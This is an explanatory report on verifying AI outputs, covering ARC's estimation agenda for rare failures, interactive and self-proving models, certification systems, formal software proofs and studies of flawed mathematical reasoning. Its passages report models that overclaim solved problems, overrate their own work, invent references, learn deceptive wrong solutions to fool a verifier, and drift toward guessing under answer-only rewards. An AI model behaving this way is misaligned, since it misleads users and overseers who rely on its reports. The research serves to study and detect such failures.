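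In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) argue that the conjecture's truth would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, whereas if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models. They propose testing a similar conjecture on neural networks with random weights, where the rare property is that none of a given set of inputs makes every output negative. This test requires the outputs for different inputs to be nearly independent. They show that wide, deep networks meet this requirement exactly when the units' nonlinear activation function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU doesn't meet this condition unless we subtract about 0.4 from its output.

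ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. ARC says it might change its research direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

### Doing at least as well as sampling

The conjecture includes no standard for how accurate an estimate should be. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses the benchmark of random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. With 1/ε² runs, the expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output.

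Let M(θ, c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where the input consists of a context c and a remainder x. The matching sampling principle conjectures that for every network design M there is an estimator G such that, for any weights θ, there is an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. For every ε > 0, it must then be true that:

1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
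2. Averaged over random contexts c, the squared error is no worse than for sampling: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(θ, c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M(θ, c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

The context stops the explanation π from just stating the answer. If there were only one average to estimate, π could contain that number, but the same π has to work for contexts chosen at random.

The third condition matters most, because sampling itself meets the other two. But "mechanistic" has no formal definition, so the principle is still a research goal and not a mathematical statement that could be proved. Roughly, the estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose there is reason to expect an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator can only raise its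 estimate to 100/2ⁿ, unless an explanation shows why the other inputs should also give 1.

ARC's practical interest is in rare failures. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure the probability of catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them. For such rare events, matching the squared error of sampling isn't enough because, as *ARC's Outperforming Random Sampling Explained* points out, a guess of zero already has a tiny squared error.

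An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. A second version of the principle, called "train and explain", therefore adds that for every training algorithm there is an explaining algorithm that takes about as long to run and uses the same random choices to produce the explanation π.

### Wide networks with random weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study networks with random weights and n units in each layer. Their method takes the weights of a particular network and estimates its average output over normally distributed inputs more efficiently than sampling does.

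Cumulant propagation tracks summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal, bell-shaped one.

A small example shows what each order contributes. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the first layer compute a = max(3x₁ + 4x₂, 0) and b = max(4x₁ + 3x₂, 0). Both sums have variance 9 + 16 = 25, so a and b each have mean 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The next layer computes max(a − b, 0). If we treat a and b as independent, and a − b as normally distributed, we estimate a mean of 1.65. But a and b depend on the same inputs and are positively correlated, so including their covariance lowers the estimate to 0.39. The true value is 0.28. The remaining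 error arises because a − b is not normally distributed, which higher cumulants would capture.

For a whole network, the method alternates between two steps. It first updates the cumulants for multiplication by a layer's weights, using an exact rule. It then updates them for the activation function, which it approximates by a polynomial. The method ignores cumulants above some order K. For a fixed number of layers, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

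Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to bring the squared error down to order ε², because it needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of cumulant propagation takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n faster. The result holds on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when ε² is at most of order 1/n².

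The experiments used ReLU, which the proof does not cover. At width 256 with four hidden layers, cumulant propagation beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to order 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in the current code, steps that add little to that count take up most of the running time.

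Cumulant propagation also did well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function to output whether a value was above 3, and compared the method with sampling limited to 5,695 runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. With similar computation, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 percent for events 100 times rarer.

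### What is known about trained networks

Random weights have no structure to explain, so the estimator worked without an explanation of them. The result supports ARC's claim that estimates can beat sampling, but it doesn't show that anyone can find an explanation of what a network has learned.

Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network, adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated difference between its output and that of a larger random network. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights.

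In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights. The high-order cumulants of such a network can be the largest, so ignoring them isn't safe. The explanation instead supplies the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC had not yet found an efficient way to calculate the average from these coefficients in every case.

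There is no general method for deeper trained networks, and nothing comparable exists for a language model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), states that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves identifying structure and using it in an estimate. It adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

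### Whether anyone could find the explanations

An explanation of a large model could be as large as the model itself, with billions of parts. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that finding explanations is the step in ARC's plan most likely to fail. It argues that once we can score explanations formally, finding one becomes a well-defined search, like training. Training finds billions of weights through many small improvements. If each small change to the weights requires only a similarly small change to the explanation, a search that runs alongside training could keep pace with it.

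This is a plausibility argument, and one of its premises fails in simple cases. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off under rules that fit in about 200 bits. Some regularities in it depend on moving patterns called gliders, and the patterns responsible can take more bits to describe than the rules. ARC answers that gliders matter only because they often arise by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation would find them too. ARC had found neither a clear counterexample nor a proof.

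Cryptography poses a more serious problem. Most cryptographers believe that two programs of the same length that always give the same outputs can be scrambled so well that no efficient observer can tell the scrambled copies apart. If a network's weights hid its algorithm in this way, studying the finished network could be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training creates it, which requires access to the training run. People outside the company that trains a model rarely have that access.

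No one can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC accepts sampling for facts like this because the world has not been optimised to mislead us, whereas training may have made a model look better than it is. This distinction is reasonable for the model's inputs. But a language model's weights also store many arbitrary facts about the world, and ARC has no settled way to separate the facts that need no further explanation from the behaviour that does.

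Even if the search fails for large models, ARC expects to gain a precise goal for research into how networks work internally, and a way to measure progress towards it. ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

### Explanations that nobody can read

ARC's explanations are meant for an algorithm to use, and would not give people the understanding they usually want from an explanation. The algorithm would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, so that developers can train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. ARC argues that an explanation a person can follow is probably much harder to find than one an algorithm can use, and that people may not be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

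This suits a developer who wants to know how often a model fails. Someone with a single answer from the model would learn at most how likely such answers are to be wrong, which is more like a better track record than a reason to believe that particular answer.

Such a person could not check the explanation either. The matching sampling principle does not require the estimator to verify that π describes the network correctly. In the "train and explain" version, the estimates are accurate on average because of how the explaining algorithm produced π. A recipient therefore has to trust that the sender ran that algorithm during training. The same problem arose with the hand-picked bases for which 91 passes the Miller–Rabin test.

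## Requiring a system to prove each answer

For some questions, a user can check a single answer without trusting the model's developer. The user can ask for a certificate with each answer and reject any answer whose certificate fails a simple check.

### A certificate for a greatest common divisor

Suppose a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both. It also supplies the equation

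53 = 1 × 212 − 1 × 159.

The user checks that the equation is right and that 53 divides both numbers (212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53). The equation rules out a larger common divisor, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53.

A wrong answer can pass one of these checks but never both. The number 106 equals 2 × 212 − 2 × 159, but it does not divide 159. The number 1 divides both 212 and 159, but no multiples of them add up to 1, because every such sum is a multiple of 53.

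The multipliers are not always so easy to find. For 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, they can be −11 and 13, since 13 × 39 − 11 × 46 = 1. Euclid's algorithm finds them through a series of divisions. To check the answer, the user only has to do two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, however the model got it.

### Why "no" is harder to certify than "yes"

A solution can often serve as the certificate that a problem has one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a logical formula made of many short conditions. Finding true-or-false values that meet every condition can be very hard, but anyone given the values can check the conditions one by one.

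A system that claims no solution exists has no solution to show, but it can sometimes give a short certificate anyway. For example, 97 is prime if no smaller number except 1 divides it, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 how to certify such claims. For 97, the certificate is the number 5 and the factorisation 96 = 2⁵ × 3. The user divides powers of 5 by 97 and finds that 5⁹⁶ leaves remainder 1, 5⁴⁸ leaves 96 and 5³² leaves 35. So no power of 5 before the 96th leaves 1, which means the first 96 powers leave 96 different remainders. None of these remainders shares a factor with 97, so they must be all the numbers from 1 to 96, and none of those except 1 divides 97.

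Most computer scientists expect that some "no" answers about logical formulas have no short certificate. If every "no" answer had one, NP would equal coNP.

### Turning a solver's log into an explanation

Constraint solvers are programs that search for values meeting a list of conditions. Suppose an organiser asks one to put talks A, B and C into slots 1, 2 and 3, with A before B, B before C, and C not in slot 3. The solver reports that this is impossible. One way to explain the result is to name a smallest set of conditions that conflict. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, describe a telecoms network where such an explanation could also suggest which condition to relax, for instance by allowing a longer route. But the smallest conflicting set may still contain too many conditions for anyone to see why they conflict. A step-wise explanation breaks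 the argument up:

1. A comes before B, so B is in slot 2 or 3.
2. B comes before C, so C is in slot 3.
3. C is not allowed in slot 3, so there is no timetable.

Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, note that solvers have often given wrong answers. Many solvers therefore now log their reasoning as they search, and a separate program can check the log line by line. The log is a proof, but it is hard to read. A line may combine several variables, as in "A is not in slot 2, or B is in slot 3". It may also mention helper variables whose meaning the user does not know, because the software introduced them when translating the user's conditions.

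Bleukx and colleagues convert these logs into step-wise explanations. Their method deletes each line that mentions a helper variable or more than one variable, and passes that line's reasons on to any later line that used it. It replaces the solver's versions of the conditions with the user's own, then removes reasons that a step doesn't need. This was up to 100 times faster than building an explanation from scratch and produced explanations of similar length. In an unlucky case, the method could delete every intermediate line and leave only the conclusion that the conditions conflict, which is valid but doesn't explain why they do.

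Showing that a reason is sufficient also depends on a "no" answer from a solver. If the bank's solver logs its proof, a customer, or more realistically a regulator, could check that answer without trusting the solver.

### Questioning the prover

A verifier can sometimes confirm a "no" by asking questions. Suppose there are two groups of six people, and everyone has exactly two friends within their group. In one group the friendships form a single ring of six, and in the other, two rings of three. Someone claims that no renaming of the people turns one network into the other. Checking every possible renaming takes 720 trials for six people and more than 10¹⁵⁷ for a hundred.

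The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles the names, shows the prover the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ in more than their names, a prover who can tell them apart always answers correctly. If they differ only in their names, the shuffled network doesn't reveal which one the verifier picked, so any prover is right only half the time and has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

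This is an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state the definition for a question x with one correct answer F(x). The verifier V is an efficient program that may use random choices, and the prover P can have unlimited computing power. V must have two properties:

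- Completeness: there is an honest prover that, for every x, makes V accept F(x) with probability 1.
- Soundness: for every prover, every x and every wrong answer y, V accepts y with probability at most s.

The number s is called the soundness error. It is 1/2 for one round of the network test and 1/2²⁰ for twenty rounds. For the greatest common divisor it is 0, and the verifier does not need to ask any questions.

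Interaction makes many more claims checkable. As *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts, Adi Shamir proved that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. One such problem is showing that a logical formula has no solution. However, the honest prover may need an impractical amount of time, so researchers also look for protocols that keep the prover's work manageable. *iSMC* (2026) presents a program that checks the behaviour of other systems and certifies its results in this way.

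The verifier's soundness also needs a proof. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked soundness proof for sumcheck, a protocol that many interactive proofs use.

It also matters which claim a protocol proves. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) develops proofs that a provider ran the agreed transformer on a request. A user who accepts such a proof knows which model produced the output, but the output may still be false.

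### Certainty without a reason

After 20 rounds of the network test, the verifier can be almost certain that the networks differ but does not know why. Each reply only named the network the verifier had picked, which the verifier already knew, so the verifier could have written out the whole conversation alone. A proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim is called a zero-knowledge proof.

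The simple version of the test achieves this only if the verifier follows the rules. A dishonest verifier could submit a third network and learn which of the two it matches. The full protocol prevents this by requiring the verifier to show first that it produced the network by shuffling one of the originals.

Anyone could write such a conversation, so a record of it convinces nobody else. In Easwaran's terms, the evidence is not transferable. Zero-knowledge proofs also fit Xu and colleagues' distinction between knowing that something explains a claim and knowing why the claim holds, because a verifier can become sure that the prover has a proof without being able to name one. *A logic of interactive proofs* (2021) extends justification logic with probabilities to describe what the two sides come to know.

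### Models that learn to prove their answers

Amit and colleagues apply interactive proofs to learned systems. A self-proving model first outputs an answer and then tries to convince a fixed verifier, which people have designed and proved sound. If questions x come from a distribution μ, the model is β-self-proving when

P(V accepts the model's answer to x) ≥ β.

At least a fraction β − s of its answers must then be correct, because V accepts wrong ones with probability at most s.

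The number β is an average over questions, like an accuracy score, but soundness holds for every question and every model. If the questions change, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but the verifier doesn't become easier to fool. The Covid classifier's users had no such protection when it was used on images from other hospitals. But soundness applies to each attempt separately. If s is 1 in 1,000 and a system may try 1,000 times to prove a wrong answer, the chance that at least one attempt passes can be as high as 63 percent.

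Amit and colleagues use two training methods. In transcript learning, an honest prover generates conversations that the verifier accepts, and the model learns to reproduce the prover's side. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own answers and proofs, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. The second method needs no honest prover, but a model can't learn from it if none of its proofs pass. They therefore start with transcript learning and then switch to reinforcement learning.

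They tested both methods on greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000, using a small transformer with 6.3 million weights. The model had to output the divisor and the two multipliers. In another variant, the training examples also included intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
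| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, a user who insisted on proof would have to reject more than a third of all answers even though they were correct. Verifier feedback helped, but the single run took over a month, while the runs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes each. The models from those shorter runs also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so they had learned to do more than copy out the algorithm.

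The best model gets about 14 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and a user can't tell which ones without proofs. If each answer must come with a proof, the user accepts about 960 answers, all of them correct, and rejects the 14 wrong ones along with 26 that were right.

Each of these models handles only one kind of question, and someone has to write a sound verifier for that kind. Nobody can write one for the claim "this patient has Covid".

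### Training the verifier as well

Where nobody can write a verifier, researchers have tried training one. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover–verifier games, in which the prover and the verifier are both learned systems. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used such a game to make a language model's solutions to school maths problems easier to read. A small model learned to judge solutions. A larger model learned to write sometimes correct solutions that the small model would accept, and sometimes wrong solutions that would fool it. People with little time to check became better at judging the honest solutions, but worse at catching the deceptive ones.

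*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) then studied further versions of these games, including zero-knowledge ones. The wider influence has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards models during training when a program confirms their answers. Amit and colleagues describe this approach as an implementation of their own method and report its use in medical reasoning, computer vision and robotics. But checks during training only improve a model's average performance, so a user who wants grounds for a particular answer has to run a check on that answer.

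A learned verifier also lacks a proof of soundness, so it may do well on typical solutions and still accept a wrong one that a prover has learned to disguise. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore classifies each guarantee by whether it limits false acceptance for every prover or only the average error over some set of tasks. It considers people who review a finished model's answers and sometimes make mistakes, as most users do.

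### What it costs to certify or decline

Some current systems certify answers in ordinary language and decline to answer when certification fails. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested one called Theoria. One language model rewrites an answer as a series of steps, each of which must rest on a citation, a calculation or the problem's own wording. Other language models judge the steps, and the system can attempt repairs before it certifies or declines. They used small open models with 14 to 20 billion weights for the main results:

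| Questions | Correct without certification | Attempts certified | Correct among certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| MATH-500 (easier maths) | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

Certification made the remaining answers much more reliable on the two hard tests, but it left most attempts without an answer. On the science questions, it also used about 19 times as much text, counting both input and output, as producing one answer.

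Voting is a simpler way to use the computation. Gupta and colleagues generated eight answers per question, which takes about as much output text as certification, and kept a result only when enough of the answers agreed. They kept results for 35 of 100 science questions, and 29 of those were right, or 82.9 percent. The difference from 87.6 percent could easily be chance. With 30 answers per question, voting kept results for 41 percent of questions, and 92.7 percent of those were right, using about 1.6 times the total text.

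A certified answer from Theoria includes steps that a reader can inspect, unlike the result of a vote. But language models judged those steps, so certification does not guarantee soundness. When Gupta and colleagues gave the certified arguments to outside models without the answer key, those models accepted only 61 to 68 percent. Some certified answers also depended on an assumption that the system had added. These were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for certified answers that needed no added assumption.

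A refusal is even less informative. Of 90 attempts on the competition problems, 19 ended in certification, 2 in a recorded refusal and 69 in a software error. In a separate run on 100 problems, 88 finished, and 52 of those failed because the system could not put the answer into the required form, so no judge saw the argument. A user should not take the lack of a certificate as evidence that the answer is wrong.

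### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal proofs can be checked without relying on an unreliable judge. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a formal proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large application of this idea. Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. A library that passes this testing has a good track record, but an untested input could still crash it.

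Claude turned the existing tests into formal statements about all inputs up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not establish this, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs.

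OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a language similar in purpose to Lean. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody will read the proofs, but trusting the result doesn't require it. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that caused writes past the end of a block of memory on certain inputs.

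These guarantees hold for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof about the complete run of an x86 program under Linux. Both projects work on the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

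Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof establishes only what its model and specification cover. A library could return the wrong result for every input and still have a valid proof that it never crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude went further for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, and proved that it follows the published standard for its data format.

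## Grading the reasoning behind correct answers

A proof checker can reject a bad step in a formal proof, but language models mostly write their arguments in ordinary prose, so a person or another model has to decide whether each step holds. In 2025 several teams checked large sets of mathematical solutions this way and found many correct answers whose arguments did not support them.

### What to count

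The simplest measure looks only at answers whose final result is correct:

flawed share = correct answers whose written argument fails / all correct answers.

An argument fails if a step it depends on does not follow from the problem and the earlier steps. For example, the reply that 91 is not prime because its digits add up to 10 fails. The measure covers only what the model wrote, not whether the model found its answer that way.

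Many studies instead report the share of all problems for which both the answer and the argument are right. If a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly and gives sound arguments for 40 of them, its accuracy falls by 40 points once arguments count, but its flawed share is 50 percent, because 40 of its 80 correct answers have flawed arguments.

Suppose a problem asks for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b. A model could substitute a = b = 1, which shows that C is at most 2, and answer "2". This is correct, but the substitution doesn't show that C = 2 works for all positive a and b. A sound argument also uses the fact that (√a − √b)² is never negative, which gives a + b ≥ 2√(ab). For a² + 4b² ≥ Cab, the same substitution suggests 5, but the correct answer is 4. Substituting a = 2 and b = 1 gives 8 ≥ 2C, so C is at most 4.

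### How training on answers can reward wrong routes

Many models learn mathematics through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The grading program checks only the final answer, so training also makes a model more likely to repeat wrong steps from solutions that reached a correct answer.

Suppose a model reaches the correct answer to some type of problem 30 percent of the time when it attempts a full proof, and 60 percent when it guesses the pattern from a few small cases. Training on final answers will then favour guessing.

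*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a side effect of this kind of training. Models trained to box a final answer so that a program can find it often did so even when a problem required only a proof. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers meet the conditions, but then mistakenly boxed only the number 2.

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) blame training on final answers for much of the flawed reasoning they found. This explanation is plausible, but their evidence is indirect because they studied two models trained this way and did not compare them with similar models trained on graded steps. They also warn that flawed solutions can end up in the data used to train later models.

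### What the 2025 studies found

Petrov and colleagues tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each of the eleven models attempted each of the six problems four times, and two experts marked each solution out of 7. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven models scored below 5 percent, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Leading models already matched top human competitors in contests that mark only numerical answers. Most of the olympiad problems asked for a proof and had no separate final answer, so these scores don't show what share of correct answers had flawed reasoning.

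*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IneqMath, a benchmark of problems that have both a final answer and an argument to grade. Each of its 200 new test problems requires finding either the best constant in an inequality or the correct sign between two expressions. One model-based judge checks the final answer. Four others check the argument for logical gaps, unjustified rounding, calculation errors and reliance on special cases, and a solution must satisfy all five judges.

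Checking the steps lowered accuracy by up to 65.5 percentage points across 29 models. OpenAI's o1 passed on only 8.0 percent of problems, and raising its output limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens (word fragments) made no difference. Telling o3-mini which theorems to use raised its score by up to 11 points, so some of its failures came from not finding the right theorem. The size of the drop is uncertain because the judge for calculation errors matched human labels only 71 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 96 percent for the other three step judges.

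Guo and colleagues had mathematics graduate students with competition experience examine solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 problems with definite answers. Each judgement went through three rounds of review. The models answered 117 problems correctly, but only 58 of those answers had sound arguments. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), none of their 13 correct answers had a sound argument.

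*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, found big differences between models. It collected 5,062 proofs by six models, which 13 judges with olympiad experience marked as correct or incorrect. For 112 problems with definite answers, the researchers collected solutions with the correct answer and then checked the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by only 8 points and o3's by almost 30. o3 gave valid proofs for 59.5 percent of its answers. Between a third and two fifths of its correct answers had flawed proofs, depending on whether that percentage counts all of its answers or only the correct ones.

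A model's score on final answers is therefore a poor guide to what share of its correct answers have flawed reasoning. That share also depends on the problems and on how strict the graders are. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow logically, while Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges which small omissions to allow.

### Competition and research problems in 2026

The best systems have since closed the gap on competition problems. AI models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100 percent at the IMO in July 2026, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The IMO marks full written solutions, so a correct answer with a bad argument would have lost points. Other models that people use may not have improved as much.

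Progress in university mathematics has been uneven. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) asked 48 experts to grade proofs for 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. A proof passed if it had at most minor gaps in presentation. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4 percent of problems and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every differential equations problem, where proofs often follow a standard recipe, but on only 27.3 percent of combinatorics problems, where a proof often has to construct something new. Newer models have replaced all three.

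Research problems remain harder to solve and to grade. For the First Proof project, ten mathematicians each contributed a problem they had solved in their own work but not yet published. The organisers ran four AI systems on the second batch of problems without human help, and 30 mathematicians assessed the results. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six problems, and that three others were not solved by any system. The ETH Zurich system used several chatbots to check and improve ChatGPT's answers. One of its builders said that some failed attempts lacked a critical idea, while others had the right approach but got details wrong.

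The test covered only models that were publicly available in June 2026. It excluded Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so it probably understated what AI could do at the time. A month earlier, an OpenAI chatbot had solved an 80-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Referees graded the First Proof answers without knowing which system had written them. According to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), they could rate an answer essentially flawless, publishable with minor revisions, or in need of major revisions, or they could reject it. References were a common weakness. The systems made factual errors even when told to check their references, and several solutions to one problem copied phrases line by line from an earlier paper without citing it. Without a citation, the reader can't look up where a borrowed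 step came from and whether it applies, even if the proof is valid.

The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that in an earlier, informal batch, the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to check. A research problem often asks for a proof of a stated claim, so there may be no final answer to compare with a key, and the grader has to judge the proof itself.

### Faults that recur in written proofs

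*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors in models' proofs into ten types. The table gives simple examples of four of these types and a real example of an invented reference.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Circular step | "√2 is irrational because 2√2 is irrational, and half an irrational number is irrational." The usual argument for 2√2 already relies on √2. |
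| Hidden assumption | "x² = 3x, so x = 3." This assumes that x is not 0. |
| Generalising from cases | "n² + n + 41 is prime for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it is always prime." For n = 40 it equals 41². |
| Proving something easier | "The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, … shrink to zero, so their sum is finite." The sum grows without limit. |
| Invented reference | Several attempts at a First Proof problem cited lemmas by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel that do not exist. |

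Hidden assumptions in a proof are harder to check than references, which a reader can look up. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, wrote for three problems from the first batch. They confirmed no invented references, but every proof depended on at least one claim that the model had neither proved nor cited. In one proof, the model called such a claim "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The rest of the argument followed correctly from this claim, but the claim was false and was exactly what the problem was meant to test.

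Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and asks a model whether the claim needed support. It found unsupported claims in only four of the eight proofs. The other four applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions did not hold, with no such phrase to flag the error. Because the sample is only eight proofs, all incorrect, it shows what the fault looks like but not how common it is behind correct answers.

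### How people and models compare as graders

Human graders make mistakes too. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of them. If each judge is wrong with probability p and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives p of about 5 percent. The true error rate may be higher, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error will still agree. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had missed an error.

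The best model judge in that study, GPT-5, agreed with the human labels 89.3 percent of the time, which is close to the human figure. But only 36 percent of the test proofs were correct, so a program that rejected every proof would agree with the labels 64 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4 percent, slightly worse than that program.

Models can be especially poor judges of their own work. OpenAI's o3 correctly judged 76.9 percent of its own proofs, compared with 85 to 88 percent of proofs by three other models. In the olympiad study, o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human experts gave them 0.9. However, using machine-checked logic problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the step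 alone. A reader who doubts a step can therefore try pasting it by itself into a new conversation.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a proof mainly needs to know how often a grader accepts a flawed one. Gonzalez and colleagues measured this for seven model judges. The last column below follows from their figures and the human pass rate of 67.7 percent, so 32.3 percent of proofs were flawed.

| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Passed proofs that are flawed |
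|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | about 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 27% |

GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest judge overall, but still passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the human one, partly because it rejected 12.3 percent of the sound proofs, which offset many of the flawed ones it passed. A grader can therefore get nearly the right pass rate for a large set of proofs and still be unreliable on individual ones.

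The wording of the instructions also affects grading, though not always for the better. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro stricter criteria, its agreement with the experts barely changed. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared three prompts on competition proofs using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The best model averaged about 88 percent, but one prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27 points, mainly by leading it to reject sound proofs.

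Naik and colleagues also examined why models accept bad proofs. Some repeated the flawed step word for word and then approved it. Others supplied a missing argument themselves and marked the proof as complete. One remedy uses this second habit by prompting the model to repair the proof, then mark it as wrong if it needed any substantial repair. They combined prompts of this kind into a vote of twelve judgements, accepting a proof only if at least eight were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 75.5 to 85.2 percent.

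### When a marking scheme makes a grader worse

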